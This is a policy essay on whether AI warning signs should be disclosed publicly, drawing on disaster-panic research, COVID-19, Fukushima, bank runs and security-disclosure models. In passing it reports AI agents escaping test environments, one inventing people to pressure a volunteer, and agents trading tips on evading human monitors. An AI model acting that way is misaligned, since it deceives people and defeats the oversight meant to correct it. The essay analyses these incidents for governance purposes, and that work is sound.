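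One reply is that officials don't know everyone who could use a warning. Belfield suggests that schools, universities, job centres and retraining providers could use advance notice of a large training run, and few officials would put a job centre on a confidential list. Peter Wildeford told Transformer that companies should disclose capabilities closer to the time they notice them, so that the public has longer to prepare. These are good points about capabilities that affect jobs, schools or computer networks, but they are less persuasive for a finding about biological weapons, because a government could identify most of the relevant laboratories and companies fairly quickly. In that case, the need for self-protection supports a wide confidential warning, and telling everyone would need a different justification.

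### Accountability

Officials can have reasons to play down a warning sign. They may be trying to attract AI companies to their country, their departments may rely on the AI system involved, or they may have told the public that it was safe. Even officials with no such motive make mistakes. People outside government can catch both the bias and the mistakes, but only if they can see the evidence. So officials should publish what they know, or enough of it for others to check their judgement.

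The FAA's treatment of Pan Am shows what can go wrong when a regulator handles warnings privately. In October 1988 an FAA inspector found that heavy manual work and "the tenuous threads of luck" were holding together the airline's security system at Frankfurt, but concluded that it met the minimum requirements. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 probably went aboard there two months later. In May 1989 inspectors found that major violations continued, and one wrote that all passengers flying Pan Am from Frankfurt were "at great risk". The FAA met with the airline, but many of the same problems remained in August. In September the head of the FAA met Pan Am's chief executive in private, and within a week the airline had corrected every violation.

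The same inspector had rated security at the other four American airlines in Frankfurt as good, so passengers could have switched if they had known. Publicity might also have prompted that one week of effort months earlier, though it would have told terrorists which airline to target. The FAA also had a conflict of interest, because the law required it to promote civil aviation as well as regulate it. Congress removed the duty to promote in 1996.

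Governments have similar conflicts of interest over AI. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business, and other departments buy AI systems from the companies whose models CAISI tests. If someone buried a finding to protect an AI company, the public would struggle to find out. These conflicts don't show that anyone has done so, and the red-teaming report that NIST never released is at most a case of political caution.

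Defenders of confidentiality can answer that other insiders could do the checking. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), the head of CISA from 2021 to 2025 proposes a weekly council where AI companies' technical leaders and senior security officials would assess incidents, near misses and new capabilities together. The council would send a classified assessment to a single White House official with the authority to act. She treats the summer's incidents as serious warnings and compares them with the scattered intelligence before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

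A council like this would be well worth having because it could connect incidents that look minor on their own. It would do less to counter the reasons for staying silent, since its members would come from the companies that built the models and the government that wants to use them. Her examples include the Challenger space shuttle, where managers inside the programme overrode a contractor's engineers who had warned about the cold before the launch. Publishing a short, unclassified version of each assessment would let outsiders ask why nobody had acted on it.

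Outsiders will sometimes misread the evidence, as many people misread the Moscow notice, but they also notice things that a small group misses. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR staff member describes working on the organisation's *Frontier Risk Report*. For months, only a tiny group within METR could see and discuss everything the companies had provided. Many new considerations came up once the group could talk to more colleagues. METR also had to ask narrow questions that it could justify in advance. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

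*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about companies. Governor Newsom commissioned the report from a group of academics and policy experts in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. It argues that greater transparency can improve accountability, competition and public trust, and it recommends a "trust but verify" approach with public information, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. It also recommends a system for reporting adverse events, but mainly to monitor models after release, and most of the incidents of 2026 happened before release. Its proposals are mostly about what companies should reveal, so they offer less help when a government keeps a finding secret.

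### Democratic choice

The public and its representatives should decide how fast to develop frontier AI and within what limits. They can't decide well without knowing how dangerous the technology is becoming. Companies and governments hold much of the best evidence, and if they withhold it, they in effect make the decision for everyone else.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, had disagreed about SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. But in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they agreed that democratic deliberation is "simply impossible" if the public has no idea what companies are building. They worried that only AI companies and a few senior officials might know about a system that could change the world, a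 situation they called "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government".

Under the main proposal, the public would learn when a frontier company first observes that a model has reached a major new capability. The company would disclose only that the model had reached it, not how. The government's AI institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Another proposal is for companies to publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, along with their reasons for believing a model won't cause a catastrophe.

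This would fill a gap, because SB 53 requires a company to publish its assessment of a model only when it releases the model. A one-paragraph notice could reach voters months earlier and give rivals little to copy. The main weakness is that Ball and Kokotajlo would use each company's own safety plan to define a major capability, so a company could avoid an announcement by setting a high threshold or testing late. The dispute over whether Anthropic's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research shows how much these decisions can depend on judgement. Anonymity is also a drawback, because anyone trying to hold the company to account needs its name, though voters deciding on a general policy may not.

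Other proposals differ widely in how much the public would see. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argues that published safety frameworks and model reports would help policymakers judge whether further regulation is necessary. These documents would reveal more about a company's general practices than about individual warning signs. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", an arms control deal between the United States and China, would let everyone see nearly everything that an AI researcher can see, apart from the models' weights and customers' data. The METR staff member likes the idea but admits that it would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and give up much of America's lead. Voters can make an informed choice about the pace of AI with far less information than Plan A would give them.

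Legislators respond to what voters care about, and voters can't care about something they have never heard of, so confidential briefings for legislators may not be enough. Sceptics may doubt that voters would use even a short public notice, because few people read evaluations of AI models and elections usually depend on other issues. But most voters would learn of a finding through journalists, campaigners and experts, as they do with climate science or drug safety. Public opinion also doesn't look settled. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. Belfield adds that early information could make overreaction less likely, because governments that learn about a powerful model at the last minute may clamp down clumsily.

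### Secrets that voters can accept

A more serious problem for the argument from democratic choice is that voters might want their government to keep some secrets. Most people would probably not want officials to publish instructions for getting a model to design a virus, so a government that withholds them is doing what its citizens would choose.

In her 1983 book *Secrets*, the philosopher Sissela Bok wrote that secrecy is not wrong in itself and that individuals need some of it to protect their privacy and plans. But she argued that it becomes much more dangerous when powerful people use it, because it can hide mistakes and abuse. Governments should therefore have to justify their secrets, rather than citizens having to prove that they need to know.

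In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) argues that democracy requires officials to account for their policies in public, but that some policies citizens would support, such as surprise inspections, can't work if they are public. He concludes that a secret is legitimate only if citizens or their accountable representatives can openly debate whether to have secrets of that kind. Under this requirement, called second-order publicity, officials can withhold the content of a secret but not their reasons for keeping it.

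The best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to actually publicize them, according to the philosopher David Luban, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. It would be easier for officials to ask themselves whether a secret policy could survive exposure, a test that goes back to Immanuel Kant, but the encyclopedia points out that a hypothetical test may leave room for actual secrecy. Luban's view seems right, since officials who imagine the public's reaction will tend to imagine that the public agrees with them.

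For frontier AI, second-order publicity would mean publishing the rules on which findings a government withholds, who decides, and when they review the decision. The government would also acknowledge that particular secrets exist, or at least say how many there are. California publishes its rules reasonably well, since anyone can read the secrecy provision in SB 53, but it is bad at acknowledging particular secrets, because the public can't see that individual reports exist until the annual summary. METR's agreement with Anthropic was better because it let METR tell readers about the redactions.

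If only one company is training a certain kind of model, announcing that the government is withholding a finding about it may reveal most of the secret. In that case, officials could include the finding in a quarterly total and explain it later. This second-order publicity also doesn't help people protect themselves, because a clinic can't patch its software against a danger it hasn't been told about. But it addresses much of the argument from democratic choice, since voters who know roughly how much their government is hiding, and why, can tell it to hide less.

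### Are the incidents just ordinary security failures?

All four arguments are weaker if the recent warning signs don't point to anything serious. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic happened because the test environments were faulty, not because models outsmarted the people in charge of them, and that years-old security standards would have prevented the failures. He also reports a rumour on Capitol Hill that Anthropic's warnings about its Mythos model were a form of marketing. Similarly, Lawyers Weekly's *Anthropic Mythos the model the myth and the mundane* argues that Australian organisations should worry more about stolen login details. These were the most common way attackers got in, at 22% of breaches in Verizon's 2025 report, although its figures predate Mythos.

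Thallam is right about a lot of this. Properly sealed tests and live monitoring would probably have prevented both Anthropic's break-ins and the episode at AISI.

But faulty test environments explain only how agents got access they shouldn't have had. They don't explain why AISI's agent invented people to pressure a volunteer, or why OpenAI's agents swapped tips on avoiding human monitors. Anthropic itself gave up the view that its incidents were mainly operational failures. Old security standards would have contained these agents, but their behaviour is still new evidence about what happens when containment fails.

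Even if Thallam were entirely right and the public should be less alarmed, that wouldn't be a reason to tell people less. He himself suggests that Congress could set up a system for reporting incidents. Once a badly configured test environment has been fixed, a description of it is also relatively safe to publish, because it gives attackers very little help, and other laboratories can use it to check their own environments. If a company let an agent loose because it ignored basic security, its customers and neighbours have good reason to want the company publicly named.

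## Whether bad news causes panic

Officials who withhold news of a danger often say they want to avoid panic. They reason that panic would do more harm than the danger itself, so the government should fix the problem quietly. According to Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021), disaster films have repeated this story since *Panic in the Streets* (1950), in which the authorities try to hide a looming catastrophe from the people of New Orleans.

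The argument that bad news causes panic has some merit. Suppose a government announces that a new AI model can break into banks. If enough people rush to withdraw their savings, a bank could fail even if no AI system had ever attacked it.

### What disaster researchers mean by panic

*The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) distinguishes two common meanings of "panic". Some writers use the word for extreme and groundless fear. Others use it for flight in which people abandon ordinary social rules, as when parents leave young children behind to save themselves. The argument for withholding warnings to avoid panic depends on something like the second meaning, because fear alone does much less damage.

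People call several other reactions panic. People who change their passwords after a breach are taking a precaution. People who buy ten packs of batteries are hoarding, which may be sensible for each of them but leaves none for their neighbours. A government that adopts a policy whose cost is out of proportion to the danger is making a political overreaction.

Quarantelli helped found the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, which has studied how people behave in floods, earthquakes, fires and similar events. In a letter quoted in the sociologist Lee Clarke's *Panic* (2002), he wrote that after nearly 700 field studies he would be hard pressed to cite more than "a very few marginal instances" of anything that could be called panic.

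Researchers who study famous panics also tend to find that they were smaller than reported. A Swedish radio station once broadcast a fictitious news report of a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. A systematic survey later found that less than 10% of the audience had believed the broadcast, less than 1% had done anything about it and nobody had fled. Quarantelli writes that only about 12% of listeners gave any credence to the 1938 American radio play about an invasion from Mars, and that the stories of mass flight came from newspapers.

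Too little alarm can be more dangerous than too much. In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. Staff told customers to leave, and most filed out calmly until smoke and flames entered the room. Clarke concludes that panic probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner.

According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, people usually panic only when they believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the escape routes seem to be closing, flight looks like the only way to survive and nobody is there to help. People who have no way out at all, such as the crew of a sunken submarine, tend not to panic.

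This research has limits. Clarke admits that there is no full statistical survey of disasters, and Quarantelli deliberately left out financial panics, which economists study separately. Most of the events involved visible dangers, and people may react more strongly to invisible ones. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. That advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. They mostly left in good order and came back within weeks, so this wasn't panic in Quarantelli's sense. The plant's operator was partly responsible for the size of the evacuation, because it had withheld how serious the accident was in order to "ease the level of panic and concern".

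The people in charge can panic too. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) describes elites as fearing panic, causing it and panicking themselves. It uses examples such as the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States and calls its own argument "evocative, not definitive". *Fear of Fear* (2003) uses the phrase "panic panic" for officials who wrongly believe that the public is about to panic and manage the crisis badly as a result. A note added in 2005 gives the example of some officials and experts who knew that the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 might be coming and decided not to warn people, for fear of a panic.

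### Wuhan

On 30 December 2019 Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report identifying a SARS coronavirus in a patient with pneumonia. She circled the virus's name in red, told the hospital and sent a photograph of the report to other doctors. That evening the hospital passed on a message from the city's health authorities warning staff not to release information about the pneumonia, to avoid causing public panic.

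The hospital's disciplinary office reprimanded Ai three days later and accused her of spreading rumours. It told her to instruct her 200 or so staff in person not to discuss the illness, and not to mention it herself, even to her husband. When some doctors asked to wear isolation gowns, the hospital refused for fear of causing panic, so Ai told her staff to wear them under their white coats. Science Integrity Digest's *Dr. Ai Fen, the Wuhan Whistle* (2020) gives a translation of the interview in which she described all this. Huang reports in *Coronavirus* that the original was later deleted in China.

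The police also acted. According to Human Rights in China's *Wuhan Police's Reprimand of Coronavirus Whistleblower Dr. Li Wenliang*, they announced in early January that they had dealt with eight "offenders" for posting false information, and they reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Ai's hospital who had warned former classmates in a private chat group. Li died of COVID-19 in February. Two doctors at other hospitals told Caixin Global (2020) that the police had reprimanded them too.

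The clearest harm was to the hospital's staff. By 9 March 2020, more than 200 of them had reportedly caught the virus and four had died. Ai said her department and the respiratory department suffered less than others, even though they saw the sickest patients, because their staff knew to protect themselves. The worst cases were in departments such as eye care and breast surgery, where nobody had warned the doctors. This is one doctor's account, not a controlled comparison, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits so well.

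The harm to the rest of the world is much less certain. Chinese officials told the public on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, three weeks after Ai's report, and closed off Wuhan on 23 January. *China's Fight Against COVID-19* cites a model by Yang and colleagues in which waiting another five days would have tripled the size of the epidemic. Acting five days sooner might therefore have cut it by about two thirds. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* reviews an unpublished model by Zhang and colleagues in which earlier social distancing could have reduced infections by as much as 98.9% by late February.

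These models estimate the benefit of acting sooner, not of speaking sooner. Even if the city had heard the doctors' warnings, it might still have waited. But people couldn't avoid crowds or wear masks because of a danger they didn't know about, so the silence very probably led to more deaths, though nobody can say how many.

Some evidence points the other way. Wuhan's mayor said about five million people had left the city before the lockdown. Many were going home for the new year holiday, but some were presumably fleeing, and people who flee an epidemic can spread it. An earlier warning might have prompted some of the same flight, though fewer of those who left would have had the virus.

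### Trump's recorded remark

On 7 February 2020 President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview that the coronavirus was "deadly stuff" and that it spread through the air. Later that month he said publicly that the number of American cases would soon be close to zero. On 19 March he told Woodward, "I still like playing it down, because I don't want to create a panic." The public heard the recordings in September.

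Trump told people that the danger was smaller than he believed it was. His defenders could point out that he had restricted travel from China at the start of February, and that leaders often try to keep people calm, but a leader can be calm and still tell people the truth about a danger.

The harm is difficult to estimate. Pei, Kandula and Shaman, epidemiologists at Columbia University, estimated in 2020 that about half of the COVID-19 deaths reported in the United States by 3 May would have been avoided if the country had adopted the same control measures a week earlier. However, governors and mayors made most of the decisions about these measures, and they had their own advisers, so it would be wrong to blame one man's tone for all of those deaths.

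Bursztyn and colleagues' *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (2020) provides better evidence that playing down a danger changes behaviour. It compares the audiences of two Fox News hosts. Tucker Carlson warned his viewers about the virus from early February, while Sean Hannity played it down for several more weeks. Areas where more people watched Hannity relative to Carlson had more cases and deaths. A president has a larger audience than either host, so Trump's reassurances probably caused deaths, though how many is unknown.

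### Fukushima

After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the Japanese government had forecasts from SPEEDI, a computer system that predicts where radioactive material will drift. It published none of them until 23 March. By then, thousands of people from the town of Namie had spent several days in a district northwest of the plant, where some of the heaviest fallout landed. Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, said in May that officials had been afraid of causing panic. The government had given forecasts to the US military on 14 March, nine days before it published any, which was the kind of double standard that angered the Lockerbie families.

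Officials also had a technical reason to hesitate. They had no reliable measurements of how much radiation was escaping, so SPEEDI relied on an assumed figure. A government committee concluded that SPEEDI's forecasts could still have helped people choose when to leave and in which direction, while a parliamentary commission doubted that they were accurate enough to guide the first evacuations. The committee seems right that a rough forecast with a clear caveat would have been better than none for a mayor choosing an evacuation route.

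The silence exposed people to radiation they could have avoided, but it probably killed few, if any. The United Nations committee that studies radiation has found no health effects among residents that it could attribute directly to radiation from the accident.

The Fukushima evacuation did far more harm than the radiation. The prefecture attributes more than 2,000 deaths to the disaster's aftermath, including the stress of displacement and interrupted medical care. Supporters of the panic argument could fairly cite these deaths, but the government ordered most of the evacuation, and many of the dead were frail patients who needed careful transport and didn't get it. Better information about where the radiation was going might have let more of them stay put.

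### The shopping of March 2020

Shoppers' behaviour supports the panic argument better than disaster victims' behaviour does. The data firm NCSolutions reported that American toilet paper sales on 12 March 2020 were about eight times those on the same day a year earlier. Shops ran out, and people who hadn't rushed went without. Mask shortages were more serious because hospitals needed masks.

*Preparing for a Pandemic* (O'Connell, de Paula and Smith, 2021) uses records of what British households bought in the weeks before lockdown. Demand for food staples and household supplies rose sharply, mainly because more households than usual bought them. The average amount bought per trip rose only slightly. Most shoppers were taking a sensible precaution, and shelves emptied because so many did so at once.

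Keane and Neal (2021), in *Consumer Panic in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, used Google searches to measure panic buying in 54 countries. Their index rose after news of infections and after announcements of restrictions on movement within a country, but not after travel restrictions. The surge after a movement restriction largely disappeared within a week to ten days.

The panic argument is partly true, because bad news does make people stock up, which can hurt others. But the harm was mostly brief, and secrecy doesn't obviously reduce it. When people learn of a danger late, they all shop in the same week, whereas an earlier warning gives shops and factories time to restock.

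### Why people run on banks

In a bank run, the first depositors to withdraw their money are better off than those who stay calm. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained why in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), work for which they later shared a Nobel prize.

A bank promises depositors their money whenever they want it, but it has lent most of that money out for years. Imagine a bank with 100 depositors who have each put in $100. If the bank leaves the money invested, every dollar grows to $1.50 by next year. If it has to end an investment early, it gets only the original dollar back. It promises $110 to anyone who withdraws now and divides whatever is left among those who wait. If *f* is the share of depositors who withdraw now, each person who waits gets:

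$100 × 1.5 × (1 − 1.1*f*) / (1 − *f*)

If 25 people withdraw $110 each, the other 75 each get $145 next year, so they do better by waiting. If 80 withdraw, the remaining 20 get only $90 each and would have done better to withdraw too. Withdrawing becomes the better choice at about 73 withdrawals. If all 100 people try to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after paying about 90 of them.

A depositor who expects a run should therefore join it, even if she knows that the bank's investments are sound. A run can happen without hysteria. It also resembles the conditions that disaster researchers list for panic, because the chance to withdraw is disappearing and only the depositors near the front of the line will get their money out.

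True information can start a bank run. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise money. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that. Most of its deposits were above the government's insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did.

### How the 2009 stress tests calmed markets

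American regulators published bad news about banks during the 2009 financial crisis, which the panic argument would rule out if it always held for banks. They tested whether the country's 19 largest bank holding companies could survive a deeper recession, and on 7 May they published the results for each one by name. Ten needed more capital (money from shareholders that absorbs losses), about $75 billion in total.

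Publishing the results of the 2009 US bank stress tests did not cause a bank run. Most of the banks that needed more capital raised it from private investors, and Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, later called the tests one of the critical turning points of the crisis. Investors had feared that any large bank might be hiding ruinous losses, so a specific figure was less frightening than not knowing. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short but learned something from the size of the shortfalls.

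The Treasury had also promised to supply capital to any of the 19 firms that couldn't raise enough within six months. The government already insured most household deposits and was guaranteeing new bank debt. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, such guarantees prevent runs because people who wait to withdraw their money still expect to be paid. Only one of the ten, the car-loan company GMAC, needed more of the Treasury's money to fill its gap.

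Not all of the improvement was due to the tests, since share prices had been recovering since March and the Federal Reserve was buying bonds on a huge scale. Publication also works badly when the news isn't believable. The bank Dexia passed the European regulators' test in July 2011 but needed a rescue that October.

### Which pattern do AI warnings resemble?

An AI warning could start something like a bank run only if one person's precaution hurts everyone else, and for most warning signs it doesn't. If a government announces that a model can exploit a common software flaw, people who install the update also make their neighbours a little safer, and nobody gains by getting it ahead of others.

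A finding that a model can help someone build a biological weapon is more frightening, but ordinary people have no way to flee it. Some might hoard masks or medicines, as people did in 2020. Otherwise they are in roughly the same position as the submarine crew, who tend not to panic even though their situation is terrible.

The exceptions are findings about banks, payment systems and perhaps supplies of fuel and food. A partial precedent is 1999, when governments warned that computers might fail at the turn of the millennium. Clarke notes that Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, worried that people would rush to withdraw their money from banks. The Federal Reserve stockpiled extra cash, the banks fixed their software, and there was no bank run, despite years of prominent public warnings.

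Officials with a finding of this kind have a good reason to wait a few days before publishing it. In that time they could make sure there is enough cash, promise that nobody will lose savings, and get the banks to patch their systems. The promise might have to be new, because deposit insurance pays out when a bank fails and doesn't generally cover money that a hacker steals. Once the promise is in place, the stress tests suggest that publishing the finding would be safer than letting a rumour spread. This justifies a short delay for a narrow group of findings. It wouldn't have justified keeping quiet about the Medicare breach or the agents on the German wiki, since no one could have started a run on either.

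### What AI risk messages do to people

The best experimental evidence on how people respond to warnings about AI comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 to test whether talk of human extinction makes people care less about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The experiments included 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

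Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts, each group on a different topic: catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the second and third experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

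The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. People in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

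The headlines didn't consistently distract readers from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether such stories distract governments and funders, even if they don't distract individuals.

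A quarter of a point on a five-point scale is far from panic. But the experiments measured opinions, not behavior such as withdrawing savings, and five headlines in a survey are a mild stimulus. A prime minister announcing on live television that an AI system had broken into the power grid could have a much bigger effect.

### How people reacted in 2026

A harsher test came in July 2026, when OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. One campaigner called the incident a "warning shot", but the reactions collected in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) were mostly calls for better testing and for talks between the United States and China.

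Investors had their biggest scare in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown. He cited the risk that within six to 12 months an AI could lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Associated Press' *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026) reports that on the next trading day, 14 September, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.5%, though more of its stocks rose than fell. The technology-heavy Nasdaq was down 1.3% early on but closed down 0.6%. Nvidia, which makes chips for AI, fell 3.4%.

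Even that small fall is hard to interpret. Oil prices jumped on the same day and bond yields briefly reached 5%. According to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026), investors were worried about whether spending on AI could last. A slowdown would hurt a chip maker's profits even if it made everybody safer, so the fall is weak evidence of how frightened anyone was. Still, a very alarming statement from a leading AI company didn't cause a crash.

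Public opinion also moved slowly. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults taken later that week. In it, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier, a change within the poll's margin of error. Since 69% said they had followed the calls for a slowdown, the change was not small because people had missed the news. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had changed little since March, before the summer's incidents.

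Americans are worried about AI, but much of the worry isn't about rogue agents. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. In one, by Pew, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a truck driver from Minnesota said his main concern was losing his job.

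The remaining fear, political overreaction, is probably the most realistic. The poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing it down would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon could see a slowdown as a very harmful mistake. But the leaders of several AI companies had themselves asked for a slowdown, so it is hard to call the public's view hysterical. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

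Indifference may be a more common problem than panic. In August 2025, *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book in favour of halting frontier AI, described the response to earlier warning signs as "a collective shrug". Polls from 2026 suggest that people are less indifferent than that. Still, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction haven't produced sustained public pressure, and that people respond more to harms close to their own lives, such as losing work. A government that announces a control incident may therefore have to work harder at explaining why it matters than at keeping people calm.

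## Whether publication helps attackers and rivals

A warning that doesn't frighten the public could still help criminals, terrorists, hostile governments or competing AI companies. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) lists many such risks from spreading true information, but he deliberately doesn't estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness. The best evidence on these questions comes from software security, where researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish the flaws they find.

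### What a disclosure gives away

A disclosure can reveal that a dangerous capability exists, which system has it, how to elicit it and how to use it. Suppose testers find that a model can discover serious flaws in hospital software. A government could announce only that some model can do this. It could also name the model, publish the testers' prompts and tools, or publish the flaws themselves, which an attacker could exploit the same day. Announcing the capability and naming the model would tell the public most of what it needs to know while withholding most of what attackers need.

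Bostrom would call the list of flaws a data hazard, like the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. The bare announcement is less risky, but it can still be an idea hazard, because learning that something is possible may help a capable group do it. It can also be an attention hazard, because it directs people to one dangerous option among the many they might have tried.

There is at least one well-known example of an attention hazard. In 2004 the journalist Alan Cullison described files from an al-Qaeda computer he had bought in Kabul. In a 1999 message, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then started a weapons programme, but as far as anyone knows it never produced a usable weapon. An AI model that supplied the skill al-Qaeda lacked would make such a warning more dangerous, so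 officials who announce that a model can do this should probably say how serious the finding is without dwelling on how easy the model makes it to build a weapon.

Whether a government should name the system in a warning depends partly on who can use it. If the model is already being sold, naming it helps attackers choose which product to buy, but also lets customers know to watch it closely. If the model is still inside a company, attackers would have to steal it to use it, so the name is useful mainly to thieves, rivals and anyone who wants to hold the company to account.

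### Who gains more from openness

Computer scientists often say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) argues that each slogan is right in some circumstances, depending on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. These two factors give four cases.

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
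|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publishing makes little difference |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: tell defenders selectively | Military: keep it secret |

AI findings can fall into any of the four categories. A description of a badly sealed test environment belongs with open source once someone has repaired the environment. A working method for getting a model to design a virus belongs with military secrets, although the model's developer has to know about it. A model's new ability to break into common software belongs with information sharing, at least until the software's makers have had time to respond.

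Swire also explains why secrecy works worse for computers than for armies. An army that hides a trap may need it to work only once. Hackers can easily attack the same program thousands of times and learn from each failure, so they tend to find out what its makers are hiding. This applies to AI models too, but only after release, because outsiders can't experiment on an unreleased model. Anyone with an account can keep trying jailbreaks on a public chatbot, so a method of eliciting its worst behaviour may not stay secret for long.

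Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, two researchers in AI governance, conclude in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers shouldn't simply copy the norms of software security. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. For defenders, they ask whether anyone has the resources to look for a solution, whether a good one exists and how hard it is to spread. Software flaws often have good solutions that are easy to spread, because a company can write a patch (an update that removes the flaw) and send it to millions of computers. If a model writes persuasive fraudulent emails, the weakness is in human habits, which a patch can't fix.

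They are right about fraud and biological weapons. They are less clearly right about hacking, because AI models mostly find ordinary software flaws that ordinary patches can fix. Whether a fix exists therefore matters more than whether the danger comes from AI.

### A simple model of exposure

Much depends on the fix, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a government learns of a flaw in a popular program, and the program's maker will take *T* weeks to fix it. Attackers don't know about the flaw yet, but they find it independently at a rate of *r* per week. If *r* is 0.05, they have about a 5% chance of finding it in any given week.

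The chance that attackers still haven't found the flaw after *t* weeks is e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718. Adding this up over the *T* weeks gives (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*, which is the average number of weeks for which the flaw stays hidden from them. The rest is exposure, meaning time in which some attacker knows about a flaw that nobody has fixed:

Expected exposure under silence = *T* − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*

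If the government publishes everything at once, attackers know from the first day and the exposure equals *T*. But publication embarrasses the maker, so *T* should be shorter. A notice without details puts some pressure on the maker and gives attackers a hint, so *T* falls and *r* rises.

The numbers below are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that the fix takes 20 weeks if the government says nothing, 10 if it issues a notice and 6 if it publishes full details, and that a notice raises the rate at which attackers discover the flaw by 60%.

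| Policy | Time to fix | Exposure if *r* is 0.05 before any notice | Exposure if *r* is 0.01 before any notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 20 weeks | 7.4 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| Notice without details | 10 weeks | 3.1 weeks | 0.8 weeks |
| Full publication | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |

Full publication is better than silence when attackers are fairly likely to find the flaw, but much worse when they are unlikely to, because it tells them about a flaw they probably wouldn't have found. With these fix times, the two policies are equally good at an *r* of about 0.038.

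A notice does best in both columns. When attackers are unlikely to find the flaw before it is fixed, exposure under silence is roughly *rT*²/2, where *r* is the rate at which they find it and *T* is the time to fix it. Because exposure grows with the square of *T*, a notice that halves the repair time is worthwhile unless it raises *r* about fourfold. A notice that doesn't speed up the repair only helps attackers.

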